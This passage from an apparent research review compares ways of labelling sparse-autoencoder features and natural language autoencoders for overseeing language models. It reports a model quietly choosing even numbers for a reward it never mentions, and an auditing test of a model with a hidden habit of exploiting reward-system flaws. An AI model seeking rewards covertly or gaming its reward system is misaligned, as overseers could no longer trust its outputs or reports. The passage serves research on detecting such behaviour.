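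However, the "Say" tag depends on when a feature is active, not on what it does. A feature that suppresses "Austin" could also be most active on "is" just before "Austin", and the rules would name it "Say (Austin)". The swap test might not reveal the mistake, because it changes whole groups of features at once. The tags therefore help separate features that detect a concept from those that act just before the model writes it, but they do not separate features that promote a token from those that suppress it. Checking the sign of each feature's effect on its named token, either from the weights or by ablation, would solve most of this problem.

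The rules may also need adjusting for other tasks. Birardi and Paulo refined the thresholds on a few pilot graphs and did not measure how much changing the thresholds would affect the results. The method relies on a list of 87 English function words, and all four test domains involve recalling a fact in two steps.

### Labels from human tags

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use topic tags chosen by people instead of language-model labellers. The tags, such as "baseball", come from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. For each post, they calculate the share of tokens on which a feature is active. If the share exceeds a threshold, they count this as a prediction of the tag, and they compare these predictions with the tags users chose.

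Their measure of agreement is a version of the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses:

$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + c\,FP + FN} \qquad c = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$ is the number of tagged posts the feature identifies, $FP$ is the number of false alarms and $FN$ is the number of misses. $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $c$ is about 10, so one false alarm counts as much as ten misses. This favours a high threshold, which picks out posts mainly about the topic and excludes those that mention it in passing. Jørgensen and Hansen drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a low output score (the measure Arad and colleagues used to find features with clear effects), then keep the 50 best matches for each forum.

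On AxBench, a benchmark with the same three criteria as Wang and colleagues' steering score, steering with features from several forums worked about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Asking the model to include the topic worked better. Leaving out the output score reduced performance only modestly, so features that reliably detect a topic people care about often promote it too, even when nobody selects them for their effects. This fits the earlier suggestion that topic features are more likely than grammatical features to promote what their labels name.

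Better labels explain only part of the improvement. The features that the method selected steered better than random features even when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so choosing better features helped too. The researchers also chose the best steering strength for each feature, while the original AxBench study used one strength for all of them.

The method takes less than a day on one H100 machine for most forums, but 50 matches cover less than 0.04% of the roughly 131,000 features in each SAE. It also requires texts that people have already tagged, which are easy to find for baseball but much harder to find for a kind of deception that nobody has yet observed.

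### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Karne suggested as an alternative to feature labels, do not use a dictionary at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector $h$ into a few short passages of text, $z$. The other reads only the text and tries to recover the vector. Training minimises

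$$\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where AR is the copy that reconstructs the activation. In three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

An NLA describes the model's whole state at one token, so two features cannot share a label, but the description can still identify the state without correctly describing its effect. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) give the example of a description that lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then adds that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The listed words may be enough for the reconstructing model to recover the state. If so, replacing the second part with a false claim about the state's purpose could leave the training score almost unchanged. Like a detection score, the training score can therefore be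 high even when the description of the effect is wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 had completed a rhyme with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the preceding line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones and converted both versions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's activations at the line break, the model ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect in this model.

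In another test, Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number but could see in its prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's description so that even numbers led to a penalty, and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme test, because the edit did not name the output it was meant to produce.

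Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice, but point out that the state could instead represent the instructions in the prompt or a tendency towards certain outputs. This is a fair objection to the word "belief", but the successful intervention matters more to an overseer who only wants to predict what happens when the state changes. A larger limitation is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions in only two small experiments, and the even-number behaviour was sensitive to details of the prompt.

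NLAs also make false claims about the text the model has read, at a substantial rate that does not fall with further training. Their claims about themes are more reliable than those about specific details, and claims that recur at several tokens are more likely to be true. An overseer can check claims about the text against the text, but has no similar way to check claims about the model's internal reasoning.

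Despite this, NLAs have outperformed SAEs in an auditing test. The researchers gave auditing agents a model with a hidden habit of exploiting known flaws in its reward system. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without seeing the model's training data, while SAEs did not reliably improve the agents' success rate. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

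NLAs require a lot of compute, which limits how widely overseers can use them. Training one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, not counting the preparatory stage. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe a single activation, so applying it to every token becomes impractical in conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Are labels only an index?

If labels are so unreliable about effects, perhaps researchers should replace them with measurements. An engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour needs to know what an intervention does, and a table of measured effects shows this directly. Researchers don't need labels to judge an SAE either, since *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* presents ways to measure how interpretable features are without them. On this view, a label only helps people look up a feature, so a vague or shared label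 does little harm.

The usual reply is that people cannot oversee millions of features without words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point about earlier interpretability tools, which "don't speak for themselves". Measuring the effects of every feature in a dictionary is also slow. Ablating each of 131,000 features in 64 texts would take about 8.4 million runs, and each run would produce a separate change for every token in the vocabulary. Someone would still have to work out which of those changes amount to deception. Šekrst and Geld regard intervention as the sounder test but also argue that it does not scale.

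Verbal labels only partly solve the problem of scale. At ten seconds per label, reading 131,000 labels would take about nine working weeks. In practice, overseers search the labels, so they find the right feature only if its label is one they would think to search for. In DeLeeuw and colleagues' lying game, for example, the feature that led the model to confess had a label about articles and linking words.

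The two positions are therefore less opposed than they seem. An overseer can search the labels for a few dozen candidates and measure only those. It would also be sensible to run the model on examples of the behaviour and find which features change it most when ablated, since this would include features with unexpected labels. But the claim that vague labels do little harm holds only if someone takes the measurements. Otherwise, people will treat the label as a description of the feature's effect, because they have no other information.

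### A record for one feature

A short record could keep the label and the measurements together. The one below is for feature A from the earlier toy example. Feature A is active on plural nouns and promotes "are", feature B lowers "are" and raises "of", and feature C is active only on plural nouns in algebra textbooks. The additional numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Plural noun, promotes "are" |
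| Trigger | Plural nouns, most strongly as the subject of a sentence. Detection score 0.91, discrimination score 0.78 |
| Effect of ablation | Lowers the logit for "are" by about 1 per unit of activation. Same sign in 94% of 500 texts |
| Effect of amplification | Raises "are" throughout the natural range of 0 to 7. Text becomes repetitive above 20 |
| Contexts tested | English news and fiction |
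| Not tested | Other languages, computer code, conversations |
| Nearest features labelled "plural nouns" | **B:** active on mostly the same words (activation similarity 0.9), but lowers "are" and raises "of". **C:** never active on the same words as A, but has the same effect when active |

An engineer who wanted the model to write "are" less often after plural nouns could see from this record that ablating A should help, that also ablating B would undo part of the change, and that C matters only if the input includes algebra. The row for untested contexts would have been useful for Karne's "Olympic athletes" feature, whose label didn't show that the feature could miss a sentence in Serbian Cyrillic.

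Such a record would apply to only one SAE. If researchers retrained the SAE with a different random seed, they would have to find A's replacement, if there was one, and repeat the measurement on it.
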